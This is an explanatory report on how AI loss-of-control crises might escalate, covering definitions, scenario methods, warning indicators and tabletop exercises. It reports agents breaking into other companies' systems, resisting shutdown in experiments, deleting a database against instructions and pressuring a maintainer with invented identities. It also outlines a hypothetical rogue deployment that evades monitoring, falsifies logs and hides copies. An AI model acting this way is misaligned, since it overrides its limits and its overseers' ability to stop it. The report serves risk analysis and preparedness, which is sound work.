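# Modelling how AI loss-of-control crises could escalate when none has been observed

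## What is an AI loss-of-control crisis, and has one been observed?

An AI loss-of-control crisis is an event in which people can no longer direct, constrain, stop or reverse what AI systems do, and the usual methods for handling a computer incident do not end the problem. No such crisis has occurred. Researchers and governments want to know how one could develop, since it might well begin as a small failure of a kind companies already handle.

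The subject mostly concerns AI agents, which are AI models connected to software tools so that they can carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code or sending messages, with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that the developer OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack and several smaller events led governments to publish guidance on what had been a largely theoretical subject.

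No AI loss-of-control crisis has been observed, so researchers model how a contained failure might become uncontained. Some write scenarios or run exercises with officials. Others estimate probabilities, simulate how unsafe behaviour spreads between agents, or use game theory. All of this work depends on how loss of control is defined, and current definitions differ.

### Definitions of loss of control

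The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that works on security policy, defines loss of control in *AI Loss of Control Risk* as a "hypothetical state" in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted outcomes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts created by the UN General Assembly, defines it more briefly in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as people's inability to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own.

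The two definitions overlap but would classify some cases differently. Suppose an agent deletes a company's records and every backup, and an engineer then easily switches it off. People have regained control under the panel's definition, but something remains lost under the Institute's because nobody can restore the records. Now suppose an agent does exactly what its operator wants, but the operator has no working means of stopping it. Only the panel's definition covers this case, because it concerns what people are able to do, while the Institute's requires the agent to have departed from a constraint.

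The panel's word "reliably" also matters, because an operator who stopped an agent once, perhaps by luck, has not shown that the next attempt would work.

American legislators have proposed a much broader definition. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill of September 2025 summarised by the Institute for Security and Technology, lists behaviours that count as a "loss-of-control scenario", including acting against an instruction and operating beyond the system's intended scope. Many ordinary software faults would qualify. The breadth of the definition greatly affects any count of cases. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, found 11.3 "loss-of-control incidents" a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, according to Hindustan Times. A definition that required operators to be unable to stop the system would produce a far lower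 count, possibly zero.

In the rest of this report, loss of control means a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain, stop or reverse what an AI system does. This definition combines the Institute's and the panel's.

### Control incidents, near misses and crises

Most recorded events are smaller than this and need their own name. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and NSA (National Security Agency) supplied one. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order told agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

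The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The definition therefore excludes prompt injections, such as when an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page.

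The definition also doesn't require harm. An agent that leaves its test environment has caused a control incident even if it affects nothing outside. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "incident" for events that cause actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". An escape that counts as an incident in Washington could therefore be recorded as a hazard in an OECD database.

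NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent that moves machinery or makes a payment without authorisation would also cause a control incident, even if no hacking was involved.

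Excluding adversaries makes sense for an investigator who wants to know why an agent misbehaved. It makes less sense for a model of escalation, because an agent hijacked by an attacker might spread just as far as one that exceeded its task unprompted. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company makes a related complaint, that the exclusion is a blind spot for the affected organisations.

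"Near miss" has two meanings. The three agencies use it for an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Safety researchers in other fields use it more broadly, for an unplanned event that caused no major loss but could have done so under somewhat different conditions. The broader meaning applies below, so a control incident, in which an agent did cross a boundary, can also be a near miss if it caused no major loss but could have.

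A loss-of-control crisis is a loss of control so wide or so persistent that ordinary incident response does not end it. The US guidance, as summarized in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, gives a fair picture of ordinary response. Operators shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, and revoke any credentials the agents obtained. They also rebuild compromised systems, close hidden routes back in, and check that containment works before they restart anything. The agencies' definitions include no term for a loss of control that continues after these steps, and the agencies leave a severity scale to future work.

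MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a NIST workshop report's warning that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. Workshop participants were particularly worried that agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond.

### Three meanings of escalation

Escalation also has more than one meaning. A failure escalates when it spreads, does more harm or becomes harder to reverse, for example when agents that had access to one company's servers gain access to another's. Parties to a conflict escalate when each responds to the other with a more drastic step. An operator might cut off an agent's network access, the agent might respond by hiding copies of itself, and the operator might then shut down a whole data centre. Two governments that blame each other for the same incident could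 escalate in the same way. Incident staff "escalate" a report when they pass it to someone with more authority, for example from an engineer to a director and then to a government agency.

The models below cover growing failures and parties that raise the stakes. They include reporting only where it affects one of these, such as when a late report gives a failure more time to grow.

### Has a loss of control already happened?

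Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks an AI loss-of-control crisis has already been observed. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he told a conference in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times. His example was the July attack, in which he said OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure to its agents. He added that such events have so far stayed in cyberspace but could easily occur in financial markets.

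*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article on military uses of AI, takes the opposing view. It ranks four kinds of failure from least to most serious: an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention, and a system that nobody can bring back under control. It argues that recent disclosures belong among the less serious kinds because people contained them. Its main example is a British government evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Staff isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers.

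Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of example. Russell refers to agents that operated inside two companies' systems for days, whereas the article discusses a British test that ended quickly and a group of minor cases at the developer Anthropic. The rest depends on what "cannot stop" means. OpenAI could presumably have halted its agents on any day in early July if anyone there had known what the agents were doing. OpenAI therefore never lost control if an unused ability to stop a system counts as control, but it lost control for a while and then regained it if control requires that people notice a problem in time to act. The article's own standard leans towards the stricter reading, since it requires that people be able to intervene "within the time the mission requires". By that test, Russell's description of the July attack seems defensible. The attack was a control incident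 by any definition and arguably a brief, local loss of control, but it was not a crisis, because people did stop it.

Other writers object to how people describe these events. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, written by someone who works for a data company, attributes two sets of 2026 cases to failures of configuration, network monitoring and boundary-setting. The UN panel partly agrees. It calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the July attack, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Better network settings would fix the security problem but not the one caused by training.

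People also disagree about how reassuring containment is. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that halting this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control today's agents, let alone more capable ones. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. An incident can be described as contained only after someone has found it, and discovery can be slow. In one case that supports Verma's argument, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar.

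Models have circumvented shutdown mechanisms in experiments, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. But there is no known case outside an experiment in which people discovered that an AI system was acting outside its limits, used every means they had to stop it, and failed. There is also no known case of agents sustaining themselves indefinitely on computers whose owners were trying to remove them. The Institute's warning scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs at scale. The July attack had some features of Level 4, including attempts at concealment, but nothing on the public record resembles Level 5.

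A crisis on that scale would be hard to miss, so the lack of any recorded case is good evidence that none has happened. This reasoning does not apply to small failures, which may have occurred without anyone noticing.

### A hypothetical chain of five steps

A single invented example makes it easier to compare the different kinds of model. It begins with a rogue deployment, meaning AI agents running on computing resources without the owner's authorisation or effective monitoring. "Rogue" describes only where and how the agents run, not their motives, so Techdirt's objection does not apply.

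1. **Agents start a rogue deployment.** A company has set agents to work on its internal software. Some of them copy an AI model onto spare machines in the same data centre and run it there, where no monitor records its activity.
2. **The deployment goes undetected.** Staff notice that the data centre is a little busier than usual and put it down to a new project.
3. **The deployment gains further access.** The agents find passwords in internal files and use them to enter the systems of a cloud provider and a customer.
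4. **The response fails.** An engineer at the customer finds the intrusion. The company shuts down every affected machine it knows of, but copies elsewhere keep running and regain the lost access.
5. **People cannot restore control.** The three companies and the authorities together can neither find all the copies nor switch off the systems that host them without unacceptable damage.

If the company's staff had investigated the extra load at step 2, the scenario would have ended as a control incident. It becomes a crisis only at step 5. NIST, NSA and CISA seem to consider the opening steps realistic, since they advise operators to watch especially closely any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model unmonitored.

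The early steps have partial precedents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of two companies' systems. Steps 4 and 5, as described here, have no precedents.

### Risk models, conditional probability and calibration

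The chain is a scenario, meaning a specified path from a first failure to an outcome. It becomes a risk model when someone adds probabilities and estimates of harm, usually for several scenarios together. An insurer's flood model, for example, lists ways a river might burst its banks, with an estimate of how likely each is and what it would cost.

Most of the probabilities in a chain are conditional, meaning that they give the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies had dealt with 50 rogue deployments and that 10 had gone undetected for more than a week. The conditional probability of such a delay, given a rogue deployment, would be about 20%. The escalation probability, which is the conditional probability that a given incident or near miss grows into a crisis, matters most to planners.

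Calibration means fitting a model's numbers to evidence, so that events with a modelled probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can do this well because they find out every day whether it rained.

The lack of any recorded crisis weakens all three. Risk modellers cannot check whether a real crisis would follow one of the paths they list or one they left out. Researchers also understand too little about how an AI system's capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control, so *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on external factors such as the system's intended use and the environment in which it runs.

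To estimate the conditional probability of step 5 given step 4, a researcher would divide the number of failed responses that ended in a crisis by the total number of failed responses. Both numbers are zero, so the result is undefined. Researchers can use real incidents to estimate the probabilities of the early steps, but for the last steps they have to use other sources, such as experiments, analogies or expert opinion.

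Models of loss-of-control crises are hard to calibrate because the available evidence barely distinguishes one model from another. If one model gives a 1% chance of a crisis each year and another gives 10%, a year without a crisis has a probability of 99% under the first and 90% under the second. Such a year therefore does little to show which model is closer to the truth.

The Institute for Security and Technology writes that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority, but this figure is a threshold for action, not an estimate of the risk. The UN panel's brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and the panel does not treat its own uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

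## How are escalation scenarios built?

Researchers have no past crisis to work from, so they build scenarios in two main ways. Some collect and sort scenarios that other writers have imagined. Others start with an organisation that uses AI, work out who supervises the system and how, and then look for ways that supervision could fail.

### Collecting scenarios from the literature

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They first checked whether each work contained a scenario. A passage counted only if it gave causal detail, either by narrating the events that led to an outcome or by arguing, abstractly but in detail, how an AI system could cause it. A general warning that machines might take over would not count.

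They then checked that each scenario concerned loss of control. Most of the works never used the phrase, so the researchers compared the scenarios with four definitions, taken from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the American bill described above, the International AI Safety Report, and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. A scenario had to fit at least one. Because the bill's definition is so broad, this test was probably easy to pass. Forty scenarios remained.

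The last filter, which was much stricter, required a scenario to describe its outcome concretely enough for the researchers to put a price on it, using either a published estimate for a similar disaster or their own rough calculation. Only 12 scenarios passed. Four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

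Stix and colleagues scored these 12 on severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence has two parts, because people may have to stop the AI system from doing anything more and also stop whatever process it has already set off. Cost in dollars served as the measure for both, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

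A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71.

The researchers then divided the scale into three degrees of loss of control:

- **Deviation** does limited harm and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from an American government assessment of national risks. One example is a coding agent that deleted a company's database after instructions to change nothing. None of the 12 scenarios falls here.
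- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. The four extinction scenarios fall here.

No scenarios fall at the bottom of the scale, and Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" should not refer to small events. A more mundane explanation is that people who write about losing control of AI mostly write about disasters, and that selecting scenarios by cost favours outcomes whose cost someone has already estimated. The researchers themselves suspect that extinction is over-represented because its cost is so easy to calculate.

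A bigger problem for anyone studying escalation is that both scores use the same estimate, because the researchers could not estimate persistence separately. Every scenario therefore sits on a diagonal line. The chart has no place for an agent that nobody can remove but that has done little damage so far, which is an important stage in many escalation stories.

The reviewers also grouped the scenarios by outcome, because the mechanisms were usually too tangled to separate. In one scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, for example, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, which drastically slows hospitals and ports. People then take the systems offline while the AI resists removal. The severity assigned to this scenario depends on the damage and hardly at all on the order of events. The review is therefore a good guide to how writers think a crisis would end, but offers little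 help in understanding how it would get there.

### Starting from the people in charge

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better suited to finding the path. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, developed it for industries such as aviation. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that STPA's users think of an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits rather than as a chain of broken parts.

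Suppose a company has an AI agent that writes and runs code, and a team that monitors it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) works through the full version of this case.

The analysts first list losses, which are outcomes the company cannot accept, such as a leak of its secret code. They then list hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that the agent is sending sensitive data outside the company. The analysts reverse this to get a safety constraint, which is that the agent must not send such data outside the company.

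Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. Managers set rules for the monitoring team, and the team can shut the agent down. The team learns what the agent is doing from logs and alerts, and reports to the managers.

The third step is to check each order on the diagram against STPA's standard list of four ways an order can be unsafe. The team might fail to shut the agent down when it is leaking data, shut it down when nothing has leaked, act too late, or keep it off for the wrong length of time, such as for days after the problem is fixed. Needless shutdowns belong on the list because lost work is also a loss. They could also make a leak more likely in the long run, since a team that has just been blamed for a false alarm may hesitate at the next alarm.

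Finally, the analysts ask why each of these would happen, and the answers are the loss scenarios. For the late shutdown, Mylius suggests that the team might hold back because researchers are under pressure to finish their work. The alert might also arrive late. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to piece together how a typical AI developer supervises its internal agents. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act. Or the team might see the alert but misread it because they underestimate what the agent can do, a mistake similar to the one the staff made at step 2 of the five-step chain.

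None of these scenarios requires anything to break. The data can leave the building even if the alarm sounds, the staff follow their rules and the off switch works. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, consider orders with the wrong timing or duration especially hard to prevent, because AI systems can act much faster than the people supervising them.

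They also describe how controls weaken over time. A company that has gone a long time without an accident may conclude that its precautions were unnecessary and relax them, although it may only have been lucky. Several weaknesses can build up before some event exposes them all at once.

There is some evidence that the method finds real faults. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the start. But the service was ordinary software with a known history of failure, and the judgement that the analysis would have prevented those incidents was made in hindsight.

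Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA partly because the alternatives looked worse. Event trees branch out from a single first failure, so they are poorly suited to a gradual loss of control, which may have no clear first failure. Assigning a probability to each step would require a standard way of dividing the path into steps, a record of past cases and reliable measurements of how AI systems tend to behave. The researchers think none of these exists yet.

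### When an AI system can act on its overseers

The diagram for a real company has more levels, with regulators and courts above the managers and the public above them. Oliver Sourbut, who modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, uses this hierarchy to explain escalation in the essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after Leveson's book.

Every overseer, whether a team or a government, needs information about what is happening, an understanding of it, a sensible way to decide what to do, and the power to do it. On Sourbut's account, loss of control usually starts when something damages one of these four at one level, and it escalates if that damage makes other levels easier to damage. For example, an agent might falsify its logs so that the monitoring team sees nothing wrong. The team then reports to its managers that all is well, and they give the agent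 wider access, which it can use to interfere further with monitoring.

In most industries this could not happen, because control runs in one direction. A chemical plant cannot edit the inspector's report or lobby the ministry, so if its staff miss a fault, the inspector can still find it. Sourbut argues that AI can "act back" on any level of the hierarchy. It could spread propaganda among the public, lobby legislators, sabotage the research meant to make it safer, or break into the systems that monitor it. The higher levels are then no longer an independent backup, because the system that got past the monitoring team may also be influencing the regulator.

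The first breach can be legal or political instead of technical. Sourbut's examples include a law that weakens oversight, a missed chance to pass a good law, and a consequential court ruling. Escalating feedback can also occur without a hostile AI. For example, when a company automates its research, fewer employees are left to notice or report a problem.

One recent case looks like an early attempt at acting back, in which an AI system tried to manipulate a person whose job was to check its work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that, in tests by the AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and no feedback followed.

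A vicious cycle continues only if each breach does more damage than people can repair before the next one. Sourbut doesn't estimate how fast the damage or the repairs would happen. He also thinks AI could strengthen oversight, for instance by helping investigators trace what other AI systems have done. Sourbut therefore explains how a small failure could grow, but not how often one would.

### Adversarial and accidental scenarios

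Whether the AI system is working against its overseers also affects what they should do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides cases in which people could regain control only by accepting extreme losses into adversarial and accidental ones. An adversarial case is one in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, while in an accidental case people lose control because of how they have arranged their systems and institutions. For example, many agents might interact too quickly for anyone to intervene, or a society might come to depend on AI so heavily that it cannot switch the AI off.

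Gruetzemacher sorts both adversarial and accidental cases by how deeply the AI is embedded in important infrastructure. The second dimension is the system's strategic ability for adversarial cases, and how fast events move and how tightly the systems are linked for accidental ones.

| Type | Lightly embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, less able | A nuisance system that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of simple agents that copy themselves across many devices |
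| Adversarial, more able | A system that has just escaped and has no backup yet | A power-seeking system that has prepared for attempts to remove it |
| Accidental, slower | Weakened oversight with an easy way back | Gradual dependence as human skills fade |
| Accidental, faster | A cascade of errors, like a flash crash in a stock market | Self-reinforcing behaviour across several kinds of infrastructure |

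An accidental cascade grows because systems are linked, so cutting the links should stop it. Stock exchanges halt trading in a steep fall for this reason, and nuclear reactors have rapid shutdown systems. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit breakers for AI. They would trip automatically, and operators could reset them soon afterwards.

An adversarial system would react to whatever people did, and might hide or wait for them to relax. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks or even power supplies. People would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because lifting it too early would undo its effect. Acting quickly also matters more with such a system, because one that has only just escaped still depends on computers that people can identify, and it becomes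 far harder to remove once it has spread.

The course of an accidental scenario depends mostly on how the systems are connected, while an adversarial one depends on moves and countermoves. The wrong response could do harm. Operators who reset a circuit breaker during an attack let the adversary back in, and those who treat an accident as an attack may unnecessarily keep a hospital's network down for days.

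The division has two weaknesses. Gradual dependence counts as accidental, but a circuit breaker would not help, because no sudden event would trip it and cutting the links would remove services people rely on. Intent is also hard to observe. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the agents in the summer's incidents were focused on their assigned tasks and had no broader aim. Yet the agent inside Hugging Face's systems improvised a communication channel to continue its work across short sessions. Its motive may not have been hostile, but it got around obstacles as an adversary would. A modeller would probably do better to ask whether a system adapts to the response than whether it intends to escape control.

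### From scenarios to warning signs

A scenario is more useful if it shows people what to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology borrowed a method for this from Cold War intelligence agencies, which listed what an enemy would do before an attack, such as moving forces, and then watched for those actions. The institute calls a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control an "indicator". Documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred is an "indication".

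The Institute drew up its list of seven indicators from incidents, research and discussions with specialists, and also from crisis exercises.

| Indicator | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|
| Scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | Missing or invented records of the system's reasoning |
| Manipulation | Behaviour that changes with how easily a user is influenced |
| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use |
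| Self-preservation | Concealed errors or resistance to being switched off |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | Good results in training but harmful methods in new settings |
| Model and behaviour drift | Changes to the model that nobody logged |

Applying the method to the five-step chain means asking what trace each step would leave. Agents that use stolen passwords to enter a cloud provider's systems should produce unexpected network connections. Agents running quietly on spare machines may produce little more than a higher load, so anyone relying on the list could easily miss them.

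A single indicator is weak evidence that a crisis is coming, because the Institute had already found examples of all seven by February 2026. Its warning levels therefore depend on how often the indicators appear and in what combination. Level 2 covers isolated incidents outside the laboratory. Level 3 includes cases in which two or more indicators appear together, and Level 4 includes cases with three or more.

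In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology rated the summer's incidents at Level 2. But by its own analysis, the agent that pressured the software maintainer had shown unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in a single case, a combination that appears under Level 4. The lower rating may still be reasonable, since Level 4 also mentions widespread incidents and measurable harm, and the British testers found no evidence of harm. But the scale does not specify how many of its conditions an incident must meet, so two careful analysts could rate the same events differently.

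*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a way to test whether such signs predict failures. It combines early behaviours into a risk score and compares the score with what models do in contained scenarios, where the models pursue misaligned goals and try to evade monitoring. The scenarios cover four kinds of failure, including sabotage of other agents and cooperation between agents to get past restrictions. They have to be artificial because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. A good result would therefore be useful, but it would only show that the score predicts failures its designers thought of.

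### How much to trust a scenario

A scenario is plausible if someone can explain how each step leads to the next and can point to AI systems and organisations that already do something similar. It should also give a reason for every human mistake it depends on. STPA is good for finding those reasons. The test of causal detail that Stix and colleagues used is weaker, because a thorough but wrong explanation can pass it.

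Detail can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four transitions in the five-step chain had a 50% chance of happening. Only about 6% of rogue deployments would then reach the last step. Yet psychologists have found in experiments that people often judge the more detailed version of a story to be more probable.

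A crisis could still be likely, because its probability is the total across many possible paths, including those that nobody has written down.

Analysts probably miss many of the paths by which a crisis could develop. Barrett and colleagues know of no method that guarantees finding every path. Their study excluded systems with several AI agents, and within months OpenAI disclosed that its agents had collaborated in planning the attack on Hugging Face. Stix and colleagues left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its outcome was too uncertain to estimate. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts with the same documents would produce different lists of hazards. A company could make use of these differences by having two teams work separately and compare their lists. If the lists barely overlapped, there would probably be many more hazards that neither team had found.

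Modellers can reasonably reply to much of this that they are looking for weak points, not making forecasts. STPA is designed to consider the worst case, however rare. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) identifies ways that wars between smaller powers could make loss of control more likely, for instance by encouraging the deployment of misaligned systems, but deliberately does not quantify them. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best tool available where data is scarce and the possible harm is severe.

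The work of Carlucci and colleagues shows why this can be worthwhile. In the public documents, they found a named role with authority to expand the use of an AI system but none with authority to reduce it. Such a role may exist inside companies without appearing in public documents. If no such role exists, a company can create one without first knowing whether the chance of a crisis is 1% or 10%.

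The reply works less well when the list of weak points is long, because a company cannot fix everything at once. Mylius suggests starting with the losses that matter most to the people affected. That ranks problems by how bad they would be, but a sensible order also depends on how likely they are.

Scenario writers sometimes make forecasts. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the likelihood of any of their 12 scenarios, but elsewhere in the same work they argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They base this forecast on a general argument about commercial pressure and the difficulty of ruling out malfunctions, and the scenarios do little to support it.

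## What do crisis exercises show about the human response?

In the five-step chain, AI agents cause the first failure, but people determine much of what happens next, such as how soon anyone investigates and how many machines the companies shut down. Any model of escalation therefore needs to account for what people would do and how quickly.

The human response is hard to predict. Engineers can test how fast an agent copies itself, but nobody can measure in advance how long a cabinet would argue before disconnecting part of the power grid. Its decision would depend on what ministers believed had caused the trouble, what other countries were doing, and probably who took part in the discussion. Existing research offers little help because, as Gruetzemacher points out, very little of it covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

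Researchers mainly use tabletop exercises as a substitute for experience. Players take the roles of officials or executives and talk through an invented crisis while a facilitator gives them news.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the American research organisation RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. They played members of the Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

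In the first phase, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The second phase is set a week later, when investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

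In the first phase, every group discussed who was most likely to be responsible, because the answer determined what the players wanted to do.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
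| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

Players considered these responses incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely against a rogue agent. If officials wrongly blamed China, they might start a military confrontation with a country whose help they needed, and the agents would have more time to spread.

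Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

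Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to counterattack and to work with other countries, including China, but they were unsure how to do either at short notice. Their ideas for counterattacking ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. For dealing with China, they wanted a private channel that the two governments had set up before any crisis.

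Players disagreed most clearly about what civilians should do. They discussed this in two sessions and reached no consensus in either. Some wanted to encourage civilians to help, potentially by destroying machines that could pose a risk. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck systems the country needed to end the crisis. Players in two sessions also raised concerns about security and civil rights when they considered putting shutdown switches in large numbers of networked products.

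The players found gaps in all four of Sourbut's requirements for oversight, from information to the power to act. They could not quickly trace an attack to its source or tell whether it was deliberate. They lacked a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI model within days, and many noted that most people with the right skills work for private companies. They had no response plan and no rules of engagement for an opponent of this kind.

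Players also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, since private companies own most of them and foreign companies make many of them. They consulted an official list of critical infrastructure sectors but could not tell from it what to unplug first. In one session, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks that any response would rely on.

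Many players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about a real crisis, because the designers had decided how far the agents had spread. They had also decided that investigators would identify the attacker within a week. A real government might wait much longer, or never find out. The sessions therefore give good reason to think attribution matters, but they don't indicate how long it would take.

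### When does an incident become an emergency?

The Robot Insurgency players did not have to decide whether they faced an emergency, because people had already died when the exercise began. If a crisis grew from a small failure, that decision could come late. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that AI developers' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and that specialists did not agree on the best warning signs.

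Suppose an engineer at step 3 of the chain notices that some agents have entered a customer's systems. The engineer tells a manager, who must decide whether to call the customer, the government or nobody. Without a threshold, the decision depends on the manager's judgement and perhaps on how embarrassing the call would be. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. A delay in deciding whom to call could therefore matter even if everyone acted sensibly afterwards.

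Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that players in a separate set of exercises also asked for escalation thresholds that governments had agreed in advance. Those exercises raised the question of whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted countries or more widely, including with potential adversaries. The answer would affect how well any international threshold worked, since a government cannot act on an incident it has not heard about.

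Because there are no thresholds, modellers cannot take the timing of the response from written rules. It makes sense to treat the delay as unknown and test how much the outcome changes when it lasts an hour, a day or a month.

### Repeated games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the years before a crisis. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, all competing to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund. The teams move at the same time and may keep their choices secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences.

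Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments were slow and mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Even those that took strong action early sometimes turned to other matters later. In quite a few games, the side falling behind attacked the side in the lead to stop it from finishing first.

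Negotiations under time pressure at the end of a game usually failed to satisfy both countries, and players often broke the agreements they did reach. Games tended to go better when governments coordinated effectively or when players paused development to check that the technology was safe. The failed negotiations and broken agreements are one reason to doubt that the cooperation with China that all four RAND groups wanted would be easy to arrange in a week.

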